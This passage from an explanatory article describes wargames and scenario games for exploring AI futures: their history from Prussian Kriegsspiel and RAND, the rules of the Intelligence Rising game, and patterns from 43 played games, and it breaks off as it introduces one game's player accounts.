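# Wargames and scenario games for rehearsing the social and political consequences of AI

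## What a scenario game is and why AI is studied with one

A scenario game is a structured exercise in which people in assigned roles make decisions in an invented but plausible situation, which changes in response to their decisions or when the organisers intervene. Armies have trained officers with such games for two centuries, and diplomats have played them since the 1950s. In 2017 researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began building what became Intelligence Rising, a game about artificial intelligence in which players represent governments and AI companies.

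In one turn of that game, three people playing the Chinese government, who have fallen behind, might secretly decide to steal the weights of the most advanced American model. (The weights are the numbers that hold what an AI system has learned in training, so whoever copies them has the system.) The team playing the American company doesn't know about the plan and puts its research effort into the next advance. Once every team has chosen its actions, the person running the game works out the results of all the actions together, rules that the theft has succeeded, and tells only the Chinese team. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games and listed the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events.

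The decision to steal is a move, an action that a player or team chooses. Adjudication is deciding what results from a move, whether by rule, dice or somebody's judgement. The facilitator runs the game, tells its story and often adjudicates as well. An inject is an event or piece of information that the organisers introduce. For example, they could have opened the turn by announcing that an earthquake had shut Taiwan's chip factories. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a scenario game that people play by discussion, around a table or online, usually within a few hours. Its 43 games took almost 200 hours.

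Military writers call most scenario games wargames, even those that involve no combat. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes a British defence manual that describes wargames as "safe-to-fail environments". RAND Europe prefers the term "serious games", and its definition requires that the results have no direct effect on the real world.

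### Games and their neighbours

People who plan for the future of AI also write scenarios, make forecasts, run computer models and hold drills. Each method would treat a theft of AI model weights differently.

| Method | What happens with the stolen weights | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | An author describes how the theft leads, step by step, to a crisis between China and the United States | One story, in which the author controls everybody |
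| Probability forecast | Forecasters state the chance of such a theft by a certain date, say 20% within two years | A number to check against events |
| Computer simulation | Programmers write rules for how each side reacts and run them thousands of times | A spread of outcomes that follows from the rules |
| Emergency drill | The company's own security staff cut off real servers and ring real officials | Practice, and a list of what failed |
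| Scenario game | People playing the company and the governments decide how to respond, then face each other's responses | A record of decisions and the reasons for them |

The borders between games, models, drills and forecasts are less clear than a table suggests. Ruhnke points out in an essay on conflict games that a game is also a model, since it deliberately simplifies human interaction. It differs from a purely computational model because people play the key actors, and "humans tend to make good simulators of humans." Staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) distinguish wargames from drills by equipment, so they don't count a command-post exercise with real ships as a wargame. Researchers at the Hoover Institution hold that wargames cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why an outcome came about. Experiments are needed to test whether this view understates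 or overstates what wargames can do.

### From Prussian officers to Shell

In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, demonstrated a new map game to a group of generals. The chief of the general staff, Karl von Müffling, called it a school for war. According to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), within weeks Müffling secured a royal edict that every regiment should buy a set and play regularly through the winter.

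Players of Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") moved tokens across a topographic map in real time. They worked as a staff would in the field and did not have to know the rules, because umpires applied them and hid each side's actions from the other. In *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, Henning (2021) collected 18 rulesets that Prussian officers published between 1824 and 1903. Henning considers the game's ease of entry a key advantage and its reliance on facilitators a crucial limitation.

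People kept arguing about how much to leave to the umpire. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, competitive players learned to exploit the detailed rules to win, until the rule book mattered more than tactical reality. "Free" Kriegsspiel responded to this by replacing the tables with the umpire's judgement. Only a very small number of Henning's rulesets did away with dice completely, which suggests that the free version did not take over from the mid-1870s, though historians have mostly assumed it did.

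Wargames later came to include politics. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a lecture by a political scientist who ran political games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), traces this change to the German military academy of the early 1930s, where politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry joined officers in yearly games. One game was about how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations.

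The closest predecessors of today's AI games come from the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. Two of its divisions each built a "Cold War Game" in the mid-1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's archives, compares them. The mathematicians built theirs to test strategies. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries with five-commodity economies, under fixed rules that made the result of every move calculable. A hydrogen bomb attack, for example, could cost the target 50% of its capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought of the player as "something like an analogue computer". In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player in charge of an invented Middle East then occupied both.

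RAND's social scientists found this absurd and built a rival game in which experts on a region played its governments. Teams could propose any move, but they sent it in secret to referees, who could refuse it as unreasonable or leak it to the other side in full, in part or in distorted form. A "Committee on Nature" supplied events no government controls, such as famines, popular disturbances, new technology and the deaths of important people. These events served the same purpose as injects. The social scientists played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. The last round took up nearly all the working time of 13 people for a month, including three senior American diplomats.

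*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to realism, which made players feel the seriousness of their decisions. W. P. Davison later wrote of "a sense of crushing responsibility" in the game. Later evidence is consistent with this explanation. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 political-military games held at MIT between 1958 and 1972, and players used nuclear weapons in only two. However, the RAND games differed in almost every way, including who played, and the surviving records do not explain why the mathematicians' players were so quick to bomb. A rule that turns a hydrogen bomb into a known percentage loss makes the bomb easier to use. Some of that bombing may therefore have been a rule artefact, a result that recurs because of the rules or the facilitators rather than the players' own choices. The opening situation can have the same effect. CSIS describes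 a crisis game that begins with China's leaders committed to war, their army mobilised and American forces out of position. China wins every time, so the game provides little information about how people make decisions.

Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described the social scientists' version for other scholars in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, the State Department looked into it for training, and Bloomfield adapted it at MIT. In Bloomfield's three-day game in autumn 1958, ten teams responded to a coup against the Polish regime. Bloomfield reported that practically everyone who had taken part in such exercises thought the discussion afterwards was perhaps the most valuable part.

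Scenario planning is a parallel tradition without opposing teams. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, pioneered written scenarios in the 1960s. They described plausible, though not necessarily likely, futures for planners to prepare for. Royal Dutch Shell's planners used the method before the 1973 oil crisis, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit it with helping the company handle the shock far better than its competitors did. Shell's story made scenario planning popular in business, though it is a single case. Avin (2024) explains in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that participants in scenario planning explore possible futures as one team, while a wargame places them in opposing roles. AI scenario games take the imagined future from Kahn and the opposing teams from RAND's social scientists.

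### Forms and purposes

The simplest form is the decision game. A facilitator gives players a scenario (for example, an AI model's weights are gone and a newspaper has the story) and asks each of them what they would do and why. It takes an hour or two and works well online. It often needs no adjudication, because the players discuss their answers but the answers don't change what happens next.

In a tabletop exercise, the players' answers affect what happens next, so someone has to adjudicate. One facilitator can often do this alone. If the situation is too complicated for unaided judgement, organisers may use a matrix game, which uses a grid to weigh a team's stated actions against the resources it holds or commits. Full-scale wargames last several days, sometimes more than a week, and take months or more than a year to plan. They may need a "white cell", a group that only adjudicates,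 as well as facilitators and note-takers. According to CSIS, a typical game for the US government costs between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars.

More structure makes a game more consistent but gives players less freedom. Shubik and Brewer (1971) observed in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* that players in rigid games normally cannot explore a branch that the designers left out. This is a serious loss in games about AI, because the organisers often hope to find a surprising branch.

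Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguished four purposes for policy games in a 2020 review that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem. For example, a chip engineer, a diplomat and a security officer may each expect something different to follow from the theft of an AI model, and playing the game reveals those differences. Games of alternative conditions compare the decisions players make in different circumstances, such as with and without a treaty on AI. In innovation games, players look for options that break with current policy. Evaluation games are used to judge players' actions against a standard, such as a ministry's own crisis plan.

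Teaching is a fifth purpose, and the one with the best record. In 1959 Bloomfield already thought that games had had their clearest successes in teaching, and that their use for policy planning was much more controversial. But Bartels warns in an article on military education that students in open role play can learn wrong lessons, which the experience of play reinforces. Bartels also explains why a single session makes weak research. The US Naval War College's famous games between the world wars produced new tactics because a permanent staff ran them repeatedly for years, varying the set-up and studying the results between games.

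Intelligence Rising's makers describe it as primarily a teaching game, although they also find it useful for exploring possible futures. A single game can teach its players a good lesson, but a finding about how governments behave under pressure needs repeated games, with some control over what changes between them.

### Why AI attracts the method

Helmer justified the nuclear games by saying that nobody could experiment by dropping bombs on armies and factories, so a model had to replace the experiment. Much the same is true of advanced AI. The top level in Intelligence Rising is radically transformative AI (RTAI), comparable in its effect to farming or the industrial revolution, and there are very few historical cases of that size to generalize from.

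The number of actors who matter is also small. The newest models need enormous computing power, which concentrates control in a few companies and the states that host them, so four teams can represent a good share of these actors. What each actor should do depends on the others. A company that would gladly test a system for six more months may release it early if it suspects that a rival will not wait, and the rival is reasoning in the same way. This pressure to go faster and spend less on safety because others may get there first is called race dynamics. An analyst working alone has to guess what both sides would do, but in a game the other side is played by another person, who has different assumptions and wants to win. Bloomfield thought that neither solitary thought nor friendly discussion could supply this exposure to an "antagonistic will".

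The lack of precedent is also a weakness. A Prussian umpire knew from experience how fast infantry marched, but a facilitator ruling on what a government can do with an AI system that does not exist yet has only informed opinion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed and facilitated their game, acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

Avin, one of those designers, made the case for role play in a survey of the ways people explore AI futures. Avin found a weakness in each of the others. Fiction writers are the freest to imagine, but they must entertain, which favours extremes, and they like to give AI a body, which draws attention to robots and away from algorithms and networks. Books by specialists cover one discipline in depth, and their predictions tend to be inaccurate. Expert surveys record what people believe but not why.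 Trend lines are misleading when progress jumps or feeds on itself. Studies that combine several disciplines give a fuller picture but risk groupthink. Video games let the audience act. In a modification of the strategy game Civilization V that Avin co-wrote, a player can win by building an artificial superintelligence or cause a catastrophe by building an unsafe one. But players have little part in inventing the future they explore.

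In Avin's view, role play can draw on what the other methods produce. Experts and non-experts work together through a situation built from trend data, survey results and specialists' arguments. Few realistic games of this kind about AI existed at the time, and Avin called for more. Intelligence Rising was the direct result, so Avin's survey is partly a design brief for that game, and it does not test the methods against one another. Avin also notes that gaps in players' knowledge can slow or derail the conversation, and that the quality of the exercise depends heavily on the participants and the facilitator's skill.

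## How the Intelligence Rising game is built

### From free play to a structured game

Intelligence Rising began as a role play with almost no rules. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford tried an exercise on AI strategy with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Three people played and it "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's web page about the game. Avin then received a seed grant and spent two years developing the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

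*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes this early form. Players chose their own roles, from presidents and generals to advocacy groups and the United Nations, and could attempt anything they had time for. A game ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In every turn, the players negotiated and made secret and public moves, and the facilitator told them how the world had changed. The organisers wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious, so they suggested, as a rule of thumb, that one move in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

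In one of these games, three players in Cambridge acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In the game's version of 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, but a universal basic income and other social services kept most people content. China was preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Several sources had confirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can, existed, and their confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. The facilitator had decided how fast technology advanced and what each move led to, and so shaped this future at least as much as the players did.

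Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events by then, with 3 to 70 participants each. The free format let them explore many scenarios but made it hard to identify patterns. In September 2019 they and a wider group of collaborators wrote the first structured version during a five-day workshop at FHI. A second workshop followed in February 2020, and in April the team began testing an online version. In-person games resumed in 2022.

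The structure then changed little across the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, which ran from September 2020 to July 2024. The developers added victory conditions and simplified technology development. In 2023 they added a policy tree as a counterpart to the technology tree, which shows which AI advances must come before others. CSER lists five versions of the game: an online role play, a tabletop role play, an educational board game and two free-form games, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The Prussian Kriegsspiel also had both free and rule-bound forms.

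### The charity and the film

A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has run the game since November 2022, with Avin as chair of its trustees. The nine original collaborators transferred their rights in the game to the charity. Its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) covers its first 18 months, in which it ran about 20 games for roughly 150 people. That brought the total since the project began to about 50 games. The players came from technology companies, government AI teams, think tanks and universities. The charity had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training, and was standardising its materials to make workshops more consistent.

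Donors paid for nearly all of this. Of about £232,000 in income over those 18 months, only £8,745 came from charitable activities such as workshops. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the organisation lists income of £306,500 and spending of £220,110 for the following year, to April 2025.

About £150,000 of the early donations went to a production company, Nice Light, for a documentary. In connection with the documentary, the charity helped an AI consultancy design and adjudicate three "high-stakes" games for people from government, industry and civil society. It had run two by April 2024. The film premiered in March 2026 at CPH:DOX, a Copenhagen festival, whose listing, *Intelligence Rising* (2026), describes a wargame in which the historian Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States face possible future crises. Autlook Films' *Intelligence Rising* (2026)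 gives Nice Light as the production company, so the filmed game is probably one of the three. British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) names Marc Warner, the AI entrepreneur who brought the participants together, as the designer, whereas Technology Strategy Roleplay reports that it was involved in the design. The film shares the regular game's name, but its players may have followed different rules.

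The film's makers are raising money to pair screenings with short "wargame tasters" and to run wargames for decision-makers in the United States and elsewhere (Creative Visions' fundraising page, *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*).

### The parts of the game

The standard game has four teams: two governments and two technology companies. The structured version of 2019 had eight named roles: the president and defence minister of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and AI laboratory head of Alphabet and of Tencent. With two people in each team, disagreements can arise within organisations as well as between them. The companies are updated over time. When Axios published *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* in March 2025, the company teams were firms like OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a larger group could add Google.

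A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of. At least one must be public, according to Intelligence Rising's introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, but the other can be secret. Teams commit to their actions before they learn what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the actions at once. The limit of two actions creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an attention economy, in which a government that faces a spy scandal, a treaty negotiation and mass unemployment in the same two years has to neglect one of them.

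**Research.** Each team also has AI "talent", which represents its researchers. Every turn, the team divides this talent between basic research, which opens new parts of the technology tree, and turning existing technology into something useful. The slides show three cards from the tree's first level of language technology. A paper on a general language model adds one point of talent, because good research attracts good researchers. A product that continues a user's text adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power.

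Dice represent the uncertainty of research. A team rolls one six-sided die for each point of talent on a project, and a 5 or 6 is a success. With *n* dice, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)^*n*, or 33% for one die, 70% for three and 91% for six.

The number of successes a project needs can change how a team should divide its talent. If a project needs one success, a company with six points of talent should split them between two projects, because that produces an average of 1.4 advances, compared with 0.9 from a single project. If a project needs two successes, the company should put all six points on one project, which produces an average of 0.65 advances, compared with 0.5 from splitting them. An observer might conclude that players in the first game like to experiment and players in the second like to race, even though the games differ only in the number of successes required.

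Avin and colleagues noticed early that the growing number of options in the tree overwhelmed players. Some chose at random, some took the first acceptable project, and others headed for one distant technology. The designers thought this was partly an artefact of the game but might also happen in real laboratories if AI speeds up its own development. In almost all their games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology as hard as they could, even after earlier advances had proved risky. This may reflect how people behave, but the rules also encourage it. Under the instructions in the slides, teams must assign all their talent every turn, so a team that wants to hold back can't leave its researchers idle and has to move them to other work, such as safety.

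**Powers and budget.** The remaining resources are also simple numbers. Hard power is military force, soft power covers persuasion, lawmaking and the ability to attract people, and cyber power covers hacking and defending against it. Budget pays for talent and for strengthening the three powers. Reducing a country's influence to one number leaves out a great deal, but it lets a facilitator compare a trade embargo with a cyberattack in a few seconds.

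**Concerns and global stability.** AI products can raise "concerns", which represent the harm or public alarm that follows a release. A separate number tracks global stability. In the 2019 version it was called "world chaos" and covered the side effects of AI, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change. In the slides, a higher number means more stability, and everybody loses if it reaches zero. All four teams therefore share the damage from a disruptive product, even though only the company that released it gains a point of budget.

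**Elections and treaties.** The United States holds a presidential election every two turns, matching the four-year presidential term. The election can change American policy even when no player wants it to, and China has no equivalent. Players can write any treaty they like. The facilitator can also use a check for defection, since governments do not always keep the agreements they sign.

### One turn, worked through

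The following turn is an invented example. All its numbers are imaginary, and so are some details of the rules, such as how defence cancels out attack. It is the fourth turn of a game, global stability stands at 5, and the teams have these resources:

| Team | Soft power | Hard power | Cyber power | Budget | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Chinese government | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
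| American company | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chinese company | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

During the negotiations, the two governments agree on a treaty that keeps AI agents out of their armed forces until both sides have tested the agents. The American company asks its government for protection against hackers. The Chinese government asks its own company to work on advanced research, and the company, which needs money, makes no promise. Then everyone writes down their decisions.

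| Team | Public move | Secret move | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Sign the treaty | Guard the American company's network (2 cyber) | 1 on safety |
| Chinese government | Sign the treaty | Steal the American company's research (3 cyber) | 2 on long-range planning |
| American company | Open a laboratory in Canada to attract researchers (2 budget) | Buy up chips through a front company (1 budget) | 4 on long-range planning, 1 on safety |
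| Chinese company | Give its safety tests away free (1 soft) | Hire researchers away from the American company (2 budget) | 3 on an automated call centre |

The facilitator starts with research, because the dice and the rules determine its results without any judgement by the facilitator. Long-range planning is a new technology that needs two successes. The American company, which had a 41% chance of a breakthrough, rolls 6, 5, 2 and 1 and gets it. The Chinese government rolls a 5 and a 3 for the same technology and fails to develop it. The Chinese company needs only one success for its call centre and gets it with a 6, so its budget rises by one. On safety, the US government succeeds and the American company fails.

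The theft needs more interpretation. China rolls three dice, one for each point of its cyber power, and gets two successes. The American defenders roll two dice and get one success, which cancels one of China's. The theft had a 43% chance of working, compared with 70% if nobody had been defending. It works, but the facilitator has to decide what the thieves took. Since all moves happen at once, they could have arrived before or after the breakthrough. The facilitator rules that they copied some of the methods behind it but not the finished system, and gives China two extra dice for long-range planning next turn. Because the defenders had one success, the facilitator also tells the US government privately that somebody broke in, without revealing who.

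Four other moves are quick to resolve. The laboratory in Canada succeeds and adds a point of talent. The Chinese company fails to hire anyone away, and its free safety tests fail as well. The facilitator explains that foreign companies suspected a hidden back door in the tests. No player suggested this detail, and it may make the Chinese team more suspicious of foreigners for the rest of the game. The facilitator decides without dice that the chip purchase succeeds and that chips will be scarce for every other team next turn.

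The call centre raises a concern about unemployment, which lowers stability by one point. The facilitator judges that the treaty has calmed other countries and adds the point back, so stability remains at 5. No team can respond to the unemployment until next turn, when doing so would use one of its two moves. The facilitator also uses the defection check. In this example, each government secretly writes "keep" or "break" on a slip of paper, and both write "keep". China's theft doesn't count as a breach because the treaty covers only military use, though a facilitator could reasonably have ruled that it violated the spirit of the agreement.

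This is the second turn since the last presidential election, so the United States votes again. In this example, a die roll decides the election, and the challenger wins. The same two people now play the new administration, and the facilitator tells them that their voters distrust the treaty. The turn ends with a check for whether anyone has won the game, and nobody has.

With the same moves and dice rolls, a different facilitator could have given China the complete system, or told the Americans that China had robbed them. The new president would then have taken office with proof of the theft and a treaty that voters disliked. If the game had later ended in war, the players would have chosen it, but the facilitator would have done much to cause it.

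### Winning, losing and the last roll

In the slides, a team can win in two ways. It can keep one of its powers, or its budget, three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn, which represents an unchallengeable lead. It can also win by safely developing a transformative technology, which at the time of the slides meant either AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together can do whatever a general one could. The current game uses the broader category of RTAI, which CSER defines as AI that could bring practically irreversible change. The change must be broad enough to reach most important aspects of life, and extreme enough either to alter how people measure progress and well-being or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent.

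When a team develops RTAI, a final roll determines whether it is safe. If the safety measures prove insufficient, everyone loses, including the teams that had no part in developing it. In one online game, the facilitator used a ten-sided die for this roll.

A second invented example shows how this rule affects a team in the lead. Suppose the teams have made six safety advances in total, and RTAI is safe if a ten-sided die rolls six or lower. The American company can launch now, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying everything. Or it can wait one turn for a seventh safety advance, which would make a roll of seven safe too, but its rival then has a 41% chance of finishing first and would launch immediately with only six advances.

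| | Launch now | Wait one turn |
|---|---|---|
| The company wins | 60% | 41% |
| The rival wins | 0% | 24% |
| Everyone loses | 40% | 34% |

A company should wait if it cares most about avoiding disaster and launch if it cares most about winning. The game includes this choice because real companies may face a similar one. But the rules in the slides allow only one winner, and a player who has spent four hours competing may well prefer 60% to 41%. When players in such a game rush at the end, they do so partly because of how the rules define winning. A rule that let all teams win together would give them a reason to wait.

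### What the designers gave up

With only four teams, a facilitator can follow every secret and resolve every move in a few minutes, but everyone else is left without a player. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on powerful actors and left out people with little power, though they thought role play could be adapted to include them. The facilitator decides what the missing parties do, including parliaments, smaller countries and every other AI company, and these decisions can determine the outcome of a game. In one online game, the American and Chinese players negotiated an agreement to stop research on more capable AI and believed that it would halt progress. The facilitator then explained that companies nobody was playing would carry on. This was plausible, but it greatly reduced the value of the treaty without any player having chosen it.

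Because players can propose any move, they sometimes find options that the designers had not considered. Avin and colleagues saw some players invent new products and organisations outside the research system. But open moves also make games harder to compare, since two games can diverge in the first half-hour and have little in common afterwards. The fixed teams, technology tree and dice make games somewhat more comparable, and CSER adds that they allow people with less expertise to play and facilitate. However, players will more readily choose a policy they see on a policy tree than one they have to invent, so if a certain kind of treaty became more common after 2023, the tree itself could be one reason.

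Outsiders cannot easily check for such effects. The developers shared the introductory slides during the online period but kept the facilitator's complete rules private while those were still changing.

The designers deliberately made AI progress fast. In 2020 they explained that they could not stage a realistic game about the politics of 2050 or 2100, that role play is most useful when changes are large and uncertain, and that rapid change makes a session more engaging. They also argued that decision-makers needed to prepare if transformative AI might arrive within decades. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about the speed, and they pointed out the game's bias toward fast progress in every debrief. A game usually covers 10 to 14 years and tends to end with RTAI, but because the designers chose that pace, it can only show what people do if RTAI arrives and is not evidence that it will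 arrive within 14 years. By 2025, Axios reported, AI was changing faster than the designers could keep up with. Judging how well the technology tree anticipated real advances requires comparing it with the record.

A normal game lasts four to five hours. Six half-hour rounds take three hours, and the game also needs an introduction and a debrief, in which the facilitator reveals the secret moves and players can dispute rulings. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had put a lot of effort into a shorter version and "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated game of about three hours exists. With fewer turns, early decisions would have less time to produce consequences, and players might never reach the advanced technologies that the game is about. Playing online saves travel, but Gruetzemacher has found that online players tend to lose interest or answer their email.

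## What 43 games of Intelligence Rising showed

### Who played and who kept the record

In 2025, the journal *Futures* published the review of 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as the first study to report results from using games to anticipate the future of AI. The review excludes games that used the policy tree.

The evidence is mostly what three facilitators remember. Shahar Avin ran 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. All three had helped design the game, and they wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had run no games. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing its early, middle, late and final stages and rating the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage and competition for researchers. They filled it in for 17 of the 43 games.

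To prepare for the study, Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of that person's own forms. The three facilitators separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. Saeri then led a session in which they put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into groups and named the groups.

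Writing the lists separately kept the facilitators from agreeing with whoever spoke first. But they had exchanged lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. The method also produces few numbers, so most findings are worded as "in most games" or "in quite a few games". The facilitators had no form to check their memory against for 26 of the games, and dramatic events such as a nuclear war are easier to remember than uneventful ones such as a routine treaty.

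Existing groups arranged 38 of the 43 games. Think tanks and charities arranged seven, university courses seven, student groups six, training courses outside universities six, AI companies four, academic groups three, insurance companies two and other groups three. No government body appears among the groups. The remaining five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on the risks of AI. Outside the conferences, a game usually had 8 to 12 players. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight online. None of the listed locations is in China.

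Many players knew the subject well. In 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Another 14 games had at least a couple of such people, so at least 39 of the 43 games included some. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the stories more realistic. It also means the players were unusually aware of the dangers, so any recklessness is hard to blame on ignorance.

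### Twelve patterns and a test for them

The facilitators sorted the recurring storylines and behaviours into twelve groups:

1. Spying and cyberattacks are common.
2. Several teams reach RTAI at the same time.
3. Technology companies race each other.
4. The side that is behind attacks the leader.
5. Teams form an American bloc and a Chinese bloc.
6. Taiwan comes up often but rarely decides the game.
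7. Cooperation is hard and usually needs governments to impose it.
8. Government policy is slow, and stability falls.
9. American elections disrupt long-term plans.
10. The American government and companies clash over autonomous weapons.
11. Players accumulate resources, especially AI talent.
12. Disrupted chip supplies slow AI down without stopping it.

Any of these patterns could come from the players, the rules or both. One way to tell is to imagine that the players chose their moves at random. If a pattern would still appear, the rules produce it. If it would disappear, the players' intentions matter, and the next step is to check whether the rules reward that behaviour. These checks are possible because Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the rule or game piece behind most of the patterns.

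### What the rules and facilitators produce

More than one team often developed RTAI on the final turn, and this shared finish is the clearest artefact of the rules. Typically, a breakthrough had just become public, either because one team had published it or because the facilitator had introduced it as somebody else's discovery, and several companies then put their researchers on the last step. Because a turn covers two years, a company that finishes in January ties with one that finishes in November of the following year. With one-month turns, the first company would often have the technology to itself for a while.

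Each team that reaches RTAI then rolls separately for safety, and one failure means a bad ending for everybody, so the rules make a shared victory dangerous however careful or friendly the players are. If each roll has a 70% chance of success, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one team, 49% with two (0.7 × 0.7) and 34% with three. For three teams to have a 70% chance together, each roll would need to succeed 89% of the time.

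Separate rolls make sense if each system can fail for its own reasons. But if all three teams had stolen the same system, or relied on the same safety methods, a single roll for all of them might be more realistic and would keep the chance of a good ending at 70%. Facilitators also differed in how they decided whether advanced systems were safe, so whether a game ended well may have depended partly on who ran it.

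The designers also built slow government policy into the game, so companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act first. If each company releases a product that raises one concern, a government that deals with both concerns has no action left for a treaty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Players who chose their moves at random would probably see a similar fall.

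However, the rules don't determine how governments use their actions. The facilitators saw government players struggle to invent effective regulation. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing RTAI. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. The players made these choices themselves, although they had about half an hour per turn and no civil service to help them.

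The rules may also shape which topics players worry about. Players usually discussed privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns and catastrophic risks later. The technology tree would probably produce this order by itself, because it puts modest systems first and dangerous ones last, though the facilitators see a parallel with public debate. Elections also recur because the rules schedule them.

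Taiwan is different because players often bring it up themselves. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was China's main reason for acting against the island, and Chinese forces seized the factories of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. This set Western AI companies back significantly, and China sometimes gained if it could restart production. Chips became so important that the designers added a separate rule for computing power at a participant's request.

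The players decide whether to blockade or invade, but the facilitator decides how that affects AI, so "slowed but not stopped" is mostly the facilitator's ruling. It may be a good one, since companies would still have the chips they had already bought, but repeating it in many games doesn't make it better supported. A player choice and a ruling also combined in a later game in Paris, which TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described in August 2025. The American team chose to block all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan.

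### Choices that the rules reward

When all research is public, the technology companies almost always end up in a race. They recruit researchers, poach them from each other and choose projects that will let them do more research later. The rules encourage this because a breakthrough can add talent, which makes the next breakthrough more likely, and because developing safe radically transformative AI (RTAI) wins the game.

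In most games, governments backed their companies with money, contracts or partnerships, and in a large minority they competed directly, often after nationalising a company.

Players who run companies spend a lot of time persuading governments, including the rival government, that safety matters. Near the end of the game, they either ignore safety until the last moment or try to get governments to pay for it. This is a familiar problem with shared goods, because a published safety advance helps every team but leaves the company that worked on it with fewer dice for its own breakthrough. The rules create that conflict, and players decide how to handle it. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, though the facilitators note that this might reflect the player's own opinions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

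Espionage is another choice that the game rewards. Early in a game, governments and companies use cyber power to steal or sabotage research, and governments may also bribe a rival's employees. Later, one bloc often leads in cyber power while the other leads in AI, so theft is an obvious way for the first to catch up. Companies and governments sometimes pool their cyber power to protect a laboratory, but a theft can still succeed on a roll of the dice. A theft during the final turn can allow a second team to launch RTAI immediately, and players who neglected security discover too late that they have lost their lead.

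Players steal too consistently to be acting at random, so the thefts must be deliberate. But the game's rules may encourage theft, because cyber power counts towards victory, players can use it in secret, and a facilitator, rather than a court or an angry public, decides what a thief risks. The facilitators found that a build-up of cyber power could destabilise a game more than a build-up of armies. They suggest this is because armies grow in public, and add that players seem to think hacking breaks fewer norms than military force does.

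In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. In one, China and Tencent jointly launched a cyber operation to halt Alphabet's research or steal the results. Some attacks involved troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few games teams used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to launch quickly before the next attack. In a common route to war, two American companies raced each other and their government did not intervene, until China used force to stop them.

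These attacks made the facilitators more worried about war over AI, because a state that expects its rival's RTAI to end its independence may feel justified in striking first. Whether the games support that fear depends on how bad it is to come second in reality. Under the rules, when one team wins the others lose, so a losing team has little reason to hold back. A real government in second place would still have a country to protect, but leaders who believed the rival's system would leave them no country to govern would be in much the same position as the losing players.

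### One game as its players saw it

The facilitator and three players each wrote an account of the online game in which the governments agreed to stop research on more capable AI, then learned that companies that no player controlled would continue it. This was probably the training course session that the study lists for 27 February 2021.

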